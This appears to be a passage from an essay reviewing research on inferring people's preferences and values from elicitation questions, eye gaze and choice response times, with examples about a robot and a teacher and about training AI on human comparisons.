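There is good evidence that people leave out things they care about, so a question can also bring out a value they already held. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked 28 business students choosing a summer internship to spend a week listing what they wanted from it. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a prepared list, about 15 on average. More than half of these were missing from their own lists, yet they rated the missing ones nearly as important as the ones they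 had listed, at 6.8 compared with 7.4 out of 9.

Seeing the objectives on a list may have persuaded the students that they mattered. To check that students weren't approving everything, Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it was rated only 2.9. This shows that people can reject a suggestion, but the comparison favours the missing objectives, because the students had already marked those as relevant and hadn't marked mentoring. In an earlier experiment, other students ranked their ten most important reasons for choosing a business school a week after ticking them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Even then, 35% gave first place to a reason they had originally left out. None of the experiments tested whether the longer lists changed anybody's choice.

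Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that asking people whether they intended to do something made them somewhat more likely to do it, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for socially desirable behaviour, as one would expect if a question hints at the right answer.

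Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) estimated it at 0.06 across 43 randomised health trials in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*. In the few trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, it was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Those few trials included more than half of all participants, so the earlier figure is probably too high.

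This is reassuring about surveys, but less so about the robot's request. Most of the health trials measured what people did weeks or months after a questionnaire, whereas the teacher responds within a minute of being asked to concentrate on the laptop. The effect of a suggestion could easily last through the next demonstration and be gone by the following week.

An observer can ask without supplying the answer. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) compared several ways of helping people think of more objectives. Giving people the names of general categories worked well, as did challenging them to do better while warning them that they had missed something important. Neither method lowered the quality of the lists. Showing people sample objectives helped less. Before mentioning the laptop, a robot could likewise ask whether it should be careful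 about anything else on the table. A teacher who then brings up the laptop almost certainly cares about it.

If that fails and the robot has to name the laptop, it can use a decoy, much as Bond and colleagues did. Suppose 60% of teachers steer farther from the laptop after the robot names it, and 15% steer farther from the decoy, a marker pen, after the robot names that. If suggestion works equally well for both objects, it accounts for about 15 of the 60 percentage points. This correction is rough because people may find a hint about a laptop more persuasive than one about a pen. It also applies only to teachers as a group, so it can't show which of them were being polite.

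### Where people look

An observer can avoid influencing the agent by using evidence that the agent produces anyway, such as eye movements. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used gaze to score how well drivers perceived their surroundings, understood them and anticipated what would come next. All the scores correlated with how well people drove in the virtual task. An observer can therefore use gaze to estimate a driver's general awareness without interrupting the drive to ask questions.

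Where a driver looks is an imperfect guide to whether they noticed a particular object. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a 2021 review, points out that people can look straight at an object without becoming aware of it because their attention is elsewhere, and that they take in more from the corner of the eye than researchers used to think. So an observer can wrongly conclude that a driver saw something they looked at, or missed something they didn't.

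Crash investigators call the first kind of case "looked but failed to see". A typical example is a driver who looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* describes driving-simulator experiments in which drivers pulling out at a junction failed to report an approaching motorcycle 13% to 18% of the time. Their eye movements were much the same whether or not they reported it, so a record of where they looked wouldn't have shown which motorcycles they missed.

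In the experiments, when drivers failed to report a motorcycle, they had turned their heads more often and taken longer to pull out after their first look than when they reported one. The researchers suspect that some drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it while checking the rest of the junction. If so, an observer could learn more from how long before pulling out a driver looked, and what the driver did in that time, than from whether the driver looked.

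Other experiments confirm that people miss things that are important to them. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* reports that drivers missed changes that occurred while they were looking towards the other side of a junction. Drivers with normal sight also missed changes, though less often than those who had lost part of their visual field. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard. A gun matters so much to an officer in that situation that indifference is a very poor explanation for missing it.

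The term "failing to see" may be too broad. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) divides it into six kinds and discusses how experiments can tell them apart. An observer who wants to learn about an agent's values most needs to know whether the agent had the option in mind at the moment of choice. A glance at it a few seconds earlier isn't enough to tell.

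### How long people take

The time a person takes to choose also carries information. If a friend picks a film over a hike at once, but hesitates before picking it over a museum, the friend probably likes museums more than hiking. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, explain this inference with the *drift diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough:

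$$dx = k\,(u_A - u_B)\,dt + \sigma\, dW$$

Here $x$ is the evidence so far, $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the options, $k$ is how sensitive the person is to the difference between them, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The person chooses A when $x$ reaches a threshold $h$, and B when it reaches $-h$. Without noise, someone with $k = 1$ and $h = 4$ takes two seconds to choose A if it is better by 2, and eight seconds if it is better by only 0.5. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the difference in value from the time taken.

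People also take a slower choice as a sign of a weaker preference. In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls. They rated the person's preference for the chosen item about 3 points lower on a 50-point scale for each extra second the person took to choose. About one in ten participants ignored the time.

In the second experiment, participants saw someone choose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine, then predicted a choice between B and C. The person had rejected both, so the choices alone didn't show which of the two they preferred. Participants leaned towards C, with an average of 58 on a scale where 50 meant that B and C were equally likely. They treated a slow rejection as a sign that the person had come close to choosing the rejected item.

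Speed can also be a sign of carelessness, because careless people have a low threshold and decide quickly even when they have no strong preference. In three further experiments, participants inferred weaker preferences when they learned that the person was tired or distracted. The model implies that participants should also give less weight to a careless person's timing, but only one of the three experiments found this, and the effect was small.

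The main difficulty with an ignored option is that the model assumes people compare both options. A canteen worker who dislikes curry decides on the sandwich quickly because the comparison is easy. A worker who hasn't thought of the curry may decide just as quickly because there is nothing to compare. An observer therefore can't use a fast choice to distinguish indifference from ignorance or inattention, and one who relies on the model will conclude that both workers dislike curry. A slow choice is more useful. If a worker stands at the till for eight seconds when only the sandwich and the curry are available, the worker probably has the curry in mind and finds it nearly as good.

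Gates and colleagues suggest adding gaze to the model, but point out that it could affect inferences about preference in opposite ways. Looking at something for longer makes people more likely to choose it, so the choice would be weaker evidence of preference. People also look for longer at things they already like, so a long look would be stronger evidence.

The economics paper *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers, even if the analyst has never seen the person choose between them and doesn't assume a particular form of noise. The right measure depends on how consistently the person chooses, so comparing average times isn't enough. If someone picks one option over another with probability $p$, the analyst uses the response time at the $(1-p)/p$ percentile, which is the 25th percentile for a choice the person makes 80% of the time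 and the 67th for one they make 60% of the time.

Developers can use the same signal when they train AI systems on human comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a quick judgment as a sign that one answer is much better than the other. This addresses part of Xing's complaint that a choice alone doesn't show how large the difference is. But someone who picks an answer in three seconds may have seen at once that it was better, or may not have finished reading the other one.
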